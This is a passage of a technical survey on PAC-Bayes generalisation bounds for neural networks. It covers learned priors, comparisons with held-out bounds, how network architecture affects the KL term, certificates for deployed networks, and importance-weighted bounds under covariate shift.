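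Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, varied the share on six datasets with small fully connected networks. The table shows three of them: Spambase (detecting spam e-mail, about 3,700 training examples), Bioresponse (predicting whether a molecule triggers a biological response, about 3,000) and Har (identifying which of six activities a phone's motion sensor recorded, about 8,200). Each cell gives the bound at δ = 0.025, followed by the random classifier's test error.

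| Share for the prior | Spambase | Bioresponse | Har |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.485 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.494 | 0.789 / 0.758 |
| 10% | 0.213 / 0.153 | 0.344 / 0.315 | 0.072 / 0.063 |
| 25% | 0.197 / 0.133 | 0.314 / 0.270 | 0.042 / 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.127 / 0.065 | 0.291 / 0.258 | 0.037 / 0.024 |
| 75% | 0.144 / 0.056 | 0.305 / 0.258 | 0.035 / 0.023 |
| 90% | 0.182 / 0.062 | 0.345 / 0.255 | 0.037 / 0.018 |

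Learning the prior from the first 10% of the training data brings most of the gain. On Spambase, raising the share from 50% to 90% increases the bound by more than five points while the test error hardly changes, because at 90% only about 370 examples are left to compute the bound. On Har, which has more data and is an easier task, the bound is nearly flat from 50% onwards. Using half the data for the prior is a sensible default when there are a few thousand examples, and a larger share can help when there are tens of thousands.

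### Getting more out of the data

A split loses information about the prior. If 50,000 examples shaped it, there is strong evidence that it is good, but the final bound depends only on the number of examples that came afterwards. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) recovers this evidence by splitting the risk of the posterior into two parts:

R(ρ) = [R(ρ) − c·R(π)] + c·R(π), with c between 0 and 1

The bracket is the posterior's risk minus a scaled-down version of the prior's risk. The last term is the prior's risk, which we bound in the same way using the previous stage, and so on back to the first. The gain comes from the bracket, which varies little if the posterior and prior err on the same examples. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the coin-flip form ignores variance and would lose this advantage, so the bracket needs a different inequality.

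*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) uses another method, from Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues, that splits the data into two parts and learns a prior on each. The method evaluates each posterior on the part not used to learn its prior, so every example is used once to learn a prior and once for evaluation. The bound covers any weighted mixture of the two posteriors.

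One can also learn the prior on the full sample with a differentially private algorithm, whose output changes very little if one example changes. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) proves that this gives a valid but looser bound. On MNIST, with the same fully connected network, the tightest bound was 0.21 for a classifier with a test error of 0.12. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that the training algorithm satisfies the privacy condition only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Splitting the data is simpler and has so far given much tighter bounds.

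### Which choices are free

The bound holds for all posteriors at once, so choices that affect only the posterior, including its learning rate, stopping rule, standard deviations and checkpoint, need no correction to the bound. In the 2021 study of priors, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed the bound at several stages of training and kept the posterior with the lowest one, using no extra data. A small exception is the correction for sampling a finite number of networks, which holds for one posterior at a time, so with c checkpoints δ′ becomes δ′/c. The effect of this change is negligible with 150,000 sampled networks.

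If one chooses anything that affects the prior, the split or a constant in the inequality after seeing the evaluation data, the bound needs a correction. Such choices include σ for the prior, α, the length of the prior's training and γ in the linear form. The correction is a *union bound*, which McAllester applies to his list of values for γ. With k options, δ/k replaces δ, which raises ln(1/δ) by ln k nats. Each of the k bounds then fails with probability at most δ/k, so all of them hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and one may keep the smallest. With 5,000 evaluation examples, ten options add only 0.0005 to K.

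The candidate values of σ must form a list, so a continuous search is not allowed. Dziugaite and colleagues tried twelve prior variances from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.01, which requires a correction of 2.5 nats. Breitholtz and Johansson let the user choose σ when evaluating the bound, which requires the same kind of correction. Viallard and colleagues use the evaluation sample to select among several candidate priors, and prove a bound that holds for all the candidates at once.

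The penalty for choosing among priors is no longer trivial when data are scarce. The 2021 study searched 864 combinations of settings. These fall into groups of six that differ only in how the posterior was trained, so there were 144 different priors, and choosing among them adds 5 nats to the complexity term. On Bioresponse, with 1,500 evaluation examples, this raises a bound of 0.29 to about 0.30.

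Tuning a constant in the bound on the data without correcting for it makes the bound invalid. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) call such tuning illegal in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* The coin-flip form avoids the problem because it has no constant to tune.

### Is this a held-out test in disguise?

García-Pérez and colleagues left learned priors out of their 2025 experiments because they consider the method equivalent to a train-test split on tasks as hard as CIFAR-10, but more complex. They cite Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whose posteriors hardly differ from their priors and perform no better.

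In most of these results, the posterior improves little on the prior. In the tightest result on CIFAR-10, which uses a 15-layer convolutional network and 70% of the data for the prior, the KL divergence between posterior and prior is only about 5 nats. The random classifier has a test error of 0.1475, compared with 0.1490 for the prior mean alone. Posteriors that move further from the prior sometimes have a lower test error. With nine layers and half the data for the prior, one training objective lowered the test error from 0.252 to 0.231, but its bound was 0.373, compared with 0.290 for an objective that stayed near the prior.

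*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* proposes comparing such bounds with a simple held-out bound on the prior mean. This bound treats the prior mean as a single network and uses its error on the evaluation examples, with no KL term. If the PAC-Bayes bound is not much better than the held-out bound, it shows only that the prior already had a low validation error and does not explain why networks generalise.

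The best held-out bound for a fixed network uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors on m fresh examples. It is the largest error rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is still at least δ. If the hospital's prior mean errs on 100 of the 5,000 evaluation images, the bound is 0.024 at δ = 0.05. Foong and colleagues explain that when the posterior equals the prior, the coin-flip form becomes the Chernoff bound, a looser held-out bound, with an extra term ln(2√m)/m. In this example, the extra term raises the bound from 0.025 to 0.029.

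The next table shows this comparison for four networks from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The last column is calculated with δ = 0.025, assuming that the prior mean has the same error rate on the evaluation examples as on the test set.

| Network | Evaluation examples | Prior mean, test error | Best PAC-Bayes bound | Exact binomial bound on the prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 0.0202 | 0.0279 | 0.0219 |
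| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 0.0104 | 0.0155 | 0.0116 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 15,000 | 0.217 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 15,000 | 0.149 | 0.167 | 0.155 |

The binomial bound is tighter in every row. It also covers one ordinary network instead of a random classifier, and needs no sampling of 150,000 networks. (The published PAC-Bayes bounds for CIFAR-10 even look slightly too low. From the printed error and KL of the 15-layer network, the coin-flip form gives 0.171 with 15,000 examples.)

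Dziugaite and colleagues reply that a learned prior lets the certified posterior use all the data, whereas a held-out test certifies only a network that never learned from the test examples. If that network is retrained on all the data, the certificate no longer applies. Using all the data is an advantage, but the posterior has to improve a lot on the prior mean to get a lower bound. In the hospital example with KL = 50, it would have to cut the errors on the evaluation images from 100 to about 20 for its bound to fall below 0.024, the prior mean's binomial bound.

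They also reply that a held-out test shows only that a network generalises, while a bound with a learned prior also links generalisation to the stability of training, that is, to how little the remaining data move the weights. They concede that anyone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and test on a small remainder.

PAC-Bayes should be most useful when data are so scarce that setting any aside hurts the classifier. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial one-dimensional problems with 30 to 60 examples, optimising the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound for the task. PAC-Bayes was then competitive with the Chernoff bound, but the binomial bound still gave better guarantees.

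## How tight the basic bound is for three kinds of network

Published bounds for networks trained and used on the same kind of data range from below 0.02 to above 0.7. The differences depend more on the prior than on the architecture. The oldest rows in the table below come from Dziugaite and Roy (2017), whose *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* made PAC-Bayes popular for neural networks. The newest row comes from *Bound to Disagree* by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026).

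The percentages in the table are the share of the training data used to learn the prior, and a "random" prior is centred at the random initial weights. Each bound holds for the randomized classifier with 95% to 99% confidence. The test errors are estimated on held-out images.

| Network | Source | Data | Prior | KL (nats) | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer of 600 | Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, 2 classes | random | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 |
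| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 600 | Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, 2 classes | random | 7,861 | 0.201 | 0.032 |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 1,200 | Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, 2 classes | random | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 600 | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | random | 8,300 | 0.316 | 0.092 |
| The same | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | learned, 50% | 30 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
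| Convolutional, 4 layers | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | random | 6,200 | 0.217 | 0.051 |
| The same | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | learned, 50% | 3 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Convolutional, 9 layers | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | learned, 70% | 6 | 0.238 | 0.216 |
| Convolutional, 13 layers | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | learned, 70% | 3 | 0.176 | 0.159 |
| Convolutional, 15 layers | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | learned, 70% | 5 | 0.167 | 0.148 |
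| Residual, ResNet-20 | Dziugaite and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | learned | not given | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Residual, ResNet-18 | Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | learned, 60–70% | 1.6 | 0.140 | 0.113 |

The published bounds for the 9- and 13-layer networks look slightly too low, as does the one for the 15-layer network. The coin-flip form gives 0.241 for 9 layers and 0.180 for 13.

### Fully connected networks

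In 2001 John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy computed them for networks with up to 2.4 million weights, trained on 55,000 images. They reduced MNIST to two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and first trained each network in the ordinary way until it made almost no training errors. Starting from those weights, they minimised the square-root bound over the centre and width of each weight's Gaussian. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, which gave much better bounds than centring it on zero.

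The bounds are loose, at about five to six times the random classifier's test error, but VC bounds are far looser. The best available upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks were between 26 and 187 million, so a VC bound from 55,000 images is vacuous.

Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels. It memorised them, with a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 51%. Its KL was 201,131 nats, 39 times that of the same network trained on the true labels. The margin alone was 1.35, so the bound is vacuous for this network, although it is informative for the one trained on the true labels. A bound based on counting weights can't distinguish the two networks, because they have the same number of weights.

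### How the number of weights enters KL

If prior and posterior have the same σ, KL is the squared distance divided by 2σ², and the number of weights affects KL only through this distance. ResNet-50, a standard residual network with 50 layers, has about 25 million weights. If each moves by 0.001, the squared distance is 25. At σ = 0.03, KL is then about 13,900 nats, although each weight contributes less than 0.001 nats. Even with no training errors, the coin-flip bound would be 0.24 with 50,000 examples and 0.75 with the hospital's 10,000.

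A larger σ would reduce the KL, but large networks can lose much of their accuracy with even a little noise. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the network's accuracy fell to 67%. At that σ, the same distance of 5 gives a KL of 125,000 nats, and the bound with 50,000 examples is at least 0.92.

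The number of weights directly affects the KL term when the posterior's σ differs from the prior's. With 25 million weights, a posterior only 1% narrower than the prior adds 2,500 nats to that term.

In practice, KL can grow much more slowly than the number of weights. In Dziugaite and Roy's networks with two hidden layers, going from 300 to 1,200 units per layer multiplied the number of weights by seven but raised KL only from 5,791 to 8,558 nats. A likely reason is that weights the task doesn't need can keep the centre and width they have under the prior, and so add nothing to KL.

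Some of the remaining KL has no bearing on predictions. Reordering the units of a hidden layer does not change the network's function, but KL counts the reordered network as a different one. Dziugaite and Roy prove that spreading the posterior evenly over all orderings never increases KL if the prior gives every ordering the same density. For one layer of 600 units, this reduces KL by at most ln(600!), about 3,240 nats, which is more than half of the 5,144 in the table. But a prior centred on the random initial weights does not give every ordering the same density, so it is hard to combine this reduction with the better prior centre.

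### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so it has far fewer weights than a fully connected layer between the same units. A layer that receives 64 grids of units and produces 64 more, with 3 by 3 filters, has 36,864 filter weights whatever the size of the image. If the grids are 32 by 32, a fully connected layer between the same units would need 4.3 billion.

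With random priors on MNIST, the convolutional network in the table has a KL of 6,200 nats and a training error of 5.4%, compared with 8,300 nats and 9.5% for the fully connected network. Putting the convolutional network's KL into the fully connected network's bound would lower it from 0.316 to 0.280. The convolutional network's own bound is 0.217, so roughly a third of the improvement comes from the smaller KL and the rest from the lower training error, which means weight sharing helps the bound mainly because it suits images.

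With a random prior instead of a learned one, getting a lower bound means accepting a higher test error. Ordinary training gives this convolutional network a test error of 0.009, while the random classifier with the lowest bound has a test error of 0.051. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues cut the weight on KL during training to a small fraction, the test error fell to 0.031 and the bound rose to 0.282. A different training objective, also with a reduced weight on KL, gave a test error of 0.011 and a bound of 0.497.

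A learned prior removes most of this conflict because the weights then move very little from prior to posterior. In the 15-layer network, which has about 13 million weights, a typical weight moved by less than a thousandth of σ.

The bound then improved with depth, falling by seven points from 9 to 15 layers. The gap between bound and test error stayed at about two points, so nearly all the improvement came from better classifiers. KL did not grow with depth either. With half the data used for the prior and the quadratic form as the objective, it was about 220 nats for 9 layers, 105 for 13 and 130 for 15, although the number of weights rose from 6 to 13 million.

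Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that weight updates are smaller in a space with more dimensions. Another explanation is that the deeper networks had better priors (the prior means misclassified 25%, 19% and 17% of test images), which left less for the posterior to correct. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

A loose bound can still rank networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 versions of the MNIST convolutional network on a tenth of the data, varying six settings, and the bound rose clearly with the random classifier's test error. They used the bound to choose the settings for their other experiments, so they did not need a validation set.

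### Residual networks

The two certificates for residual networks in the table use learned priors. For the ResNet-18 of Bazinet and colleagues, the KL is 1.6 nats, so training beyond the prior changed almost nothing. The bound is less than three percentage points above the test error of 11.3%, but the same architecture trained in the ordinary way on more of the data has a test error of only 5.8%.

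Hayou, Clerico and colleagues (2021) prove in *Stable ResNet* that, with a prior that uses no data, KL grows at least in proportion to the number of layers L in a standard residual network but stays bounded in a suitably rescaled one. The result is for fully connected residual networks with infinitely many units in each layer, where random weights make the outputs for any set of inputs jointly Gaussian. That distribution is the prior, and the posterior is what Bayes' rule gives after a fixed number of training examples with noisy labels.

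The cause is the variance of the outputs, which doubles with each layer under a common choice of initial weights, because each block of a residual network adds a random signal about as strong as its input. But the posterior must keep the outputs near the training labels, within a noise level that does not depend on depth. The KL divergence between a narrow Gaussian and a wide one grows with the logarithm of the ratio of their variances, so each doubling adds ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 nats, for every independent direction in which the outputs have that variance.

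The rescaled network multiplies each block's output by a small factor, for instance 1/√L. With that factor, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 1/L per layer, apart from a small contribution from the bias terms. Over all L layers it grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, however deep the network is.

We can't infer the size of the bound for a real network from this result, because it applies only to infinite width and exact Bayesian updating. Hayou and colleagues trained ordinary residual networks with rescaled blocks but did not compute bounds for them. On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), rescaling raised the accuracy of a 104-layer network from 75.1% to 77.4%.

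The effect of depth on KL depends on the prior. With a random prior, Dziugaite and Roy's KL rose from 5,144 nats for one hidden layer to 7,861 for three. With the learned priors in the table, KL is a few nats on CIFAR-10 at any depth.

### Removing what does not affect predictions

Several works from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid measuring distance between weights. The smallest change keeps KL but removes a part of it that has no effect on predictions. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function the same. But it changes the KL, and this kind of rescaling can make the KL arbitrarily large.

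In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) search for the rescaling with the smallest KL by adjusting one unit at a time. The search does not lower the bound's confidence level, because the rescaled posterior has the same error rate and the bound holds for all posteriors at once. In fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network with 5.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, the search typically cut KL to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

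These are guarantees, like the bounds in the first table. However, the proof that the search finds the best rescaling assumes a prior centred on zero, and a prior centred on the initial weights already gives much better bounds. It is unclear whether rescaling would also halve those bounds.

### Certifying the deployed network

The next table gives the main results for the remaining methods, which certify something other than a Gaussian random classifier. Vashishtha (2026) proposes the last method in the table in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*. Khoat Than and Dat Phan published the partition bound in 2025, and the value in the table is a recalculation by Bazinet and colleagues.

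| Method | What the value refers to | Data | Value | Test error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation, Göring and colleagues | unmodified ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.043 | guarantee |
| The same | unmodified ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.446 | 0.194 | guarantee |
| The same, pretrained network | nearest-neighbour classifier | ImageNet | 0.231 | 0.209 | guarantee |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset, Bazinet and colleagues | unmodified ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.174 | 0.058 | guarantee |
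| PAC-Bayes surrogate, Bazinet and colleagues | unmodified ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.281 | 0.058 | guarantee |
| Partition, Than and Phan | unmodified ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.058 | guarantee |
| Dirichlet process, Vashishtha | convolutional network, 4.2 million weights | MNIST | 0.088 | 0.008 | estimate |

Bazinet and colleagues bound the deployed network's risk using a second network, the surrogate. If the deployed network errs on an image, then either the surrogate errs on it too or the two networks give it different labels. The deployed network's risk is therefore at most the surrogate's risk plus the probability that the two networks' labels differ. Any bound that suits the surrogate can be used for the first term, and estimating the second requires only fresh unlabelled images. The deployed network needs no noise, compression or special training.

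The drawback is that errors add up. The PAC-Bayes surrogate has a bound of 0.140, and the allowance for different labels adds as much again, partly because the noise in the surrogate's weights makes its labels vary. The best surrogate, which has little to do with PAC-Bayes, is an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest.

This method makes sense when the extra images have no labels. In the experiment, the roughly 9,000 extra images did have labels, and an exact binomial test of the deployed network on them would have given a bound of about 0.064. The method is more distinctive for checking whether a replacement behaves like the original. Bazinet and colleagues compressed two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to four bits per weight for classifying Amazon reviews. For each model, they bounded the share of reviews that the compressed version labels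 differently from the original at about 2%.

Göring and colleagues use the network's *representation*, the activations of its last hidden layer. They leave out a fifth of the training images, train a network on the rest, and classify each left-out image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the representation. Their bound on the final network, which trains on all the images, adds a statistical margin to each of three rates:

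- the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier on the left-out images (5.7% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10);
- how often that classifier and the partly trained network give different labels (1.8%);
- how often the partly trained network and the final one give different labels on fresh unlabelled images (1.2%).

The first two rates help diagnose whether the representation separates the classes, but they loosen the certificate. The left-out images have labels, so one could instead measure the partly trained network's own error on them. If that error were 5%, the bound for the final network would be about 0.08 rather than 0.124.

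The ImageNet result uses photographs in 1,000 classes and DINOv2, a pretrained network with 304 million weights. DINOv2 was not trained on the evaluation images, so only the first rate remains. The guarantee covers the nearest-neighbour classifier built on DINOv2 and amounts to a held-out test on about 10,000 images. It needs no term for the number of weights because the network does not depend on the test images.

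Than and Phan had already tried to certify unmodified networks, including ones pretrained on ImageNet, with a bound that divides the input space into cells. When Bazinet and colleagues computed it for smaller datasets, they used held-out images to define the cells and avoid vacuous values. The resulting error bounds were still 0.866 on MNIST and 0.906 on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error rate of 0.9. These values are nearly equal even though MNIST is much easier, so at this scale the bound is almost uninformative about the network. It may do better on ImageNet, which has over a million training images to spread across the cells.

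### Why the Dirichlet-process values are only estimates

Vashishtha replaces the prior over weights with a prior over data distributions, using a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. Training maps each possible data distribution to a set of weights. Applying the same processing to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the KL between the resulting weight distributions is at most the KL between the data distributions. This limit does not depend on the number of weights. The published values for six networks on MNIST lie between 0.088 and 0.161.

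The problem is how Vashishtha computes KL between the data distributions. The calculation divides the space of images into 256 cells and compares only the cells' probabilities. Grouping images into cells is a form of processing, so it can lower KL but never raise it, and the bound requires a value at least as large as the true one. Vashishtha acknowledges that the exact divergence is the largest value over all possible divisions. With the uniform base distribution used in the experiments, that largest value is infinite, because the posterior gives every exact training image a positive probability and the prior gives it none.

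There also seems to be a problem with the calculation, because the published value is the training error plus 8.7 percentage points for all six networks, from a linear classifier to one with 4.2 million weights. The cells divide the images without regard to their labels, so the same calculation would give about 8.7% for a network that had memorised random labels, while its real error rate on ten digits would be 90%.

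## Measuring how far deployment data differ from training data

The multiplicative and importance-weighted forms both multiply KL by β, the largest value of the density ratio w(x), and the importance-weighted form also requires w for every source example. For most pairs of datasets these values are unknown and have to be estimated, but Breitholtz and Johansson fixed them by design in two image tasks.

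### Two tasks with known weights

The digit task combines MNIST with MNIST-M, a version of MNIST that blends the digits with patches of photographs. The source contains 1/12 of the MNIST-M zeros and 11/12 of the MNIST zeros. With each digit, the MNIST-M share rises by 1/12, up to 10/12 for the nines, and the MNIST share falls by the same amount. The target consists of all the remaining images.

Each digit is equally common in source and target. An image's weight is therefore the share of its kind that went to the target divided by the share that went to the source. For an MNIST-M zero, this is (11/12)/(1/12) = 11.

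| Digit | Share of MNIST-M images in the source | w for MNIST-M images | w for MNIST images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2/12 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6/12 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 10/12 | 0.2 | 5 |

So β is 11, although only the MNIST-M zeros have this weight, and they make up less than 1% of the source. The weights always average 1 over the source. For example, the average among the zeros is 1/12 × 11 + 11/12 × 1/11 = 1.

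The X-ray task uses two collections of chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The source contains 20% of ChestX-ray14 (22,424 images) and 223,648 images from CheXpert, 246,072 in total. The target is the other 89,696 images of ChestX-ray14. Of every 1,000 ChestX-ray14 images of a given kind, 800 go to the target and 200 to the source, so

w = (800/89,696) / (200/246,072) = 4 × 246,072/89,696 = 10.97

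The weight of a ChestX-ray14 image is also 1 divided by 9.1%, the share of the source that comes from ChestX-ray14. CheXpert images get a weight of 0 because none of them are in the target. This assumes that the collection can be identified from the image. If some kinds of image occur in both collections, their true weight is below 10.97, so β = 11 is still a safe value.

### Estimating the weights

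Usually the practitioner trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no disease labels. If p(x) is the probability it gives that x comes from the target, Bayes' rule yields

w(x) = p(x)/(1 − p(x)) × (number of source inputs)/(number of target inputs)

Suppose the classifier trains on 10,000 images from the first hospital and 5,000 from the second. The kind of image with w = 6 makes up 5% of the first set and 30% of the second, or 500 and 1,500 images. An accurate classifier gives these images p = 0.75, so the formula returns (0.75/0.25) × (10,000/5,000) = 3 × 2 = 6.

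The conversion requires accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses, especially near p = 1. In this example, p = 0.98 gives a weight of 98 and p = 0.99 gives 198.

The proof of the bound also requires weights that do not depend on the evaluation examples, a condition that Enabe and Provasi (2026) state in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*. The hospital can meet this condition by fitting the weights on the target images and the source images it already used to learn the prior.

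*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) lists two alternatives to classification that also avoid estimating the two densities separately. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the weighted source averages of many features equal the target averages. Direct estimation fits a function r(x) to the ratio itself. It might seem impossible to fit r to an unknown w, but the squared error expands to

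½ · source average of (r − w)² = ½ · source average of r² − target average of r + a constant

The middle term follows because averaging r·w over the source equals averaging r over the target. The constant doesn't depend on r, so one can minimise the rest using unlabelled samples alone. The usual version builds r from a fixed set of kernel functions. A faster variant allows negative kernel weights, solves a system of linear equations, and then sets any negative ones to zero.

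A second direct estimator fits r so that the source density multiplied by r is as close as possible to the target density in KL divergence. It does this by maximising the average of ln r over the target inputs while keeping r non-negative and its average over the source inputs at 1.

### Finding β

The largest weight is harder to estimate than a typical one. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much of the literature assumes either that w has a known upper bound or that w is unbounded but known exactly.

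The classifier can give a lower bound on β. If it labels 98% of held-out target images but only 1% of held-out source images as "target", the average weight of that 1% is about 98, so β must be at least about 98.

A sample cannot establish an upper limit on the importance weights, because it may miss rare images with large weights. For example, a kind of image that makes up one in 1,000 target images and one in 100,000 source images has a weight of 100, but a sample of 10,000 source images will probably include none of that kind. The largest weight estimated from a sample may therefore be too low to use as β.

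The safest way to set β is to work it out from how the target arose. Breitholtz and Johansson give the example of a source containing all patients with a condition and a target containing only the women among them. If women are 40% of the source, every woman's weight is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so β is 2.5.

### How errors in the weights bias the bound

If estimated weights ŵ replace w, the bound limits the source risk weighted by ŵ, which can be lower than the target risk. The target risk minus this weighted risk is the source average of (w − ŵ) times the loss. Enabe and Provasi prove that, for a loss between 0 and 1, this difference is at most the average absolute error of ŵ over the source.

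In the hospital example, suppose the estimated weight is 5 instead of 6 for the 5% of source images in question, and slightly too high for the rest, so that the average is still 1. The average absolute error is then 0.10. Because the overestimates and underestimates balance, the bias can be at most half of this, 0.05, so a bound of 0.20 would have to rise to 0.25. The actual bias is smaller if the network classifies the underweighted images well. For example, if it misclassifies a tenth of them, the bias is at most 0.005.

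Enabe and Provasi also prove a version that uses the root-mean-square error of the weights. For an error rate, the bias is at most this root-mean-square error times the square root of the unweighted source risk. With a root-mean-square error of 0.3 and a source risk of 2%, the bias is at most about 0.042. Inaccurate weights therefore matter less for a network that makes few errors on the source.

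More labelled examples do not reduce this bias, and nobody can calculate it without knowing w. One can only check that the estimated weights average 1 over the source data and that weighted source averages of features such as patient age or image brightness match the target averages.

A common way to get a finite β is to *clip* the weights, replacing every weight above a threshold with the threshold. The bound then covers the clipped risk, which is lower than the target risk. In the X-ray task, clipping at 5 would reduce every weight of 10.97 to 5, and the clipped risk would be 46% of the target risk. If the weights were right before clipping, adding 1 minus the average clipped weight makes the bound cover the target risk again. Here that would add 0.54 to the bound.

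### Effective sample size

Unequal weights also make the estimated risk noisier, because a few examples can dominate it. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of examples if all importance weights are equal, and 1 if a single example has all the weight. In a large sample, it is close to the number of examples divided by the average squared weight.

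In the X-ray task, the effective sample size is 22,424 out of 246,072, or 9.1%. The weighted error is the error on the ChestX-ray14 images in the source, so the CheXpert labels can help train the network but not evaluate it. In the digit task, the average squared weight is 2.9 and the effective sample size is 34% of the source, almost four times the percentage in the X-ray task, though β is the same. The effective sample size can't fall below the number of examples divided by β, and the X-ray task is at that limit.

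A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that the shift is small. An estimator that misses the shift gives every example a weight near 1, which makes the effective sample size close to the actual number of examples.

### A test with estimated weights

Enabe and Provasi train a *density-ratio network*, which outputs w(x), by minimising the least-squares objective above. They build the two checks on averages into training as constraints, requiring w(x) to average 1 over the source and the source averages of chosen features, weighted by w(x), to match the target averages. They then use these weights in a PAC-Bayes bound.

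The first test of the network used a problem with known weights. The source and target are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ, so w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2). With μ = 0.5 and 10,000 draws from each distribution, the root-mean-square error of the weights was 0.127 without constraints, 0.094 with the constraint on the average weight, and 0.080 when the network also had to match the averages of x and x². The network without constraints matched all these averages to within sampling noise, so passing such checks does not show that the individual weights are right.

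At larger shifts, the network underestimated the largest weights, and its estimate of the average squared weight was 26% to 87% too low. At μ = 2, the estimated effective sample size was 4.3% of the sample, but the true value was 1.8%, so a practitioner would have thought the problem easier than it was. In this example, w grows without limit as x increases, so β is infinite.

Enabe and Provasi tested the bound on this problem with the true weights, and it held in more than 99% of 200 repetitions. They then used estimated weights on real tabular data. One source and target pair came from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing records, with early calls as the source and later calls as the target. The other five were pairs of US states from census income data. They clipped the weights at 5. They set δ = 0.05, so the bound should have held in at least 95% of runs.

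| Source and target | Change in the share of positive labels | Share of ten runs in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|
| New York to Vermont, Texas to Wyoming, California to New York | roughly none | 100% for each pair |
| Florida to Alaska | 6 points | 40% |
| California to South Dakota | 14 points | 30% |
| Early to later bank calls | 42 points | 0% |

The median was 70%, below the 90% required in advance. Training with the weights reduced target error most on California to South Dakota, by 5.9%, yet the bound failed there in seven of ten runs. A lower target error from weighted training is therefore not evidence that the bound is valid.

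Enabe and Provasi trace the failures to *label shift*, a change in how common each label is, and conclude that covariate shift did not hold. The pattern fits this explanation, but six cases are too few to establish it. The share of positive labels can change even when covariate shift holds exactly. For example, a hospital with older patients sees more disease, even if the probability of disease given an image is the same as elsewhere.

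Clipping could also explain why the bound failed. In the bank data, the share of positive labels rose from 8.7% to 50.6%, so under covariate shift the positive source examples would need an average weight of 5.8. With weights clipped at 5, they can't represent more than 43.5% of the target. The bound could therefore have failed even if the relation between inputs and labels had stayed the same.

The results depended heavily on the estimation method. Both kernel-based direct estimators, run at default settings, gave nearly constant weights and an effective sample size of about 97% on every pair, which is almost the same as not weighting. A logistic regression trained to distinguish source from target data gave an effective sample size of 9% to 28%. The density-ratio network gave a lower target error than the logistic regression on five of the six pairs.

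### When overlap fails

In many standard domain adaptation benchmarks, the source and target distributions do not overlap. One uses photographs of house numbers as the source and MNIST as the target. Breitholtz and Johansson call this a blatant violation of the overlap assumption because the two kinds of image differ so much in their pixels. The source contains no images like those in MNIST, so weighting the source images cannot make them represent the target.

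One symptom is that the classifier tells source from target almost perfectly and gives nearly every source image a weight close to 0. The average weight is also far from 1, and a few odd images make up most of the effective sample. The estimate of β is huge and changes whenever a practitioner retrains the classifier with other settings.

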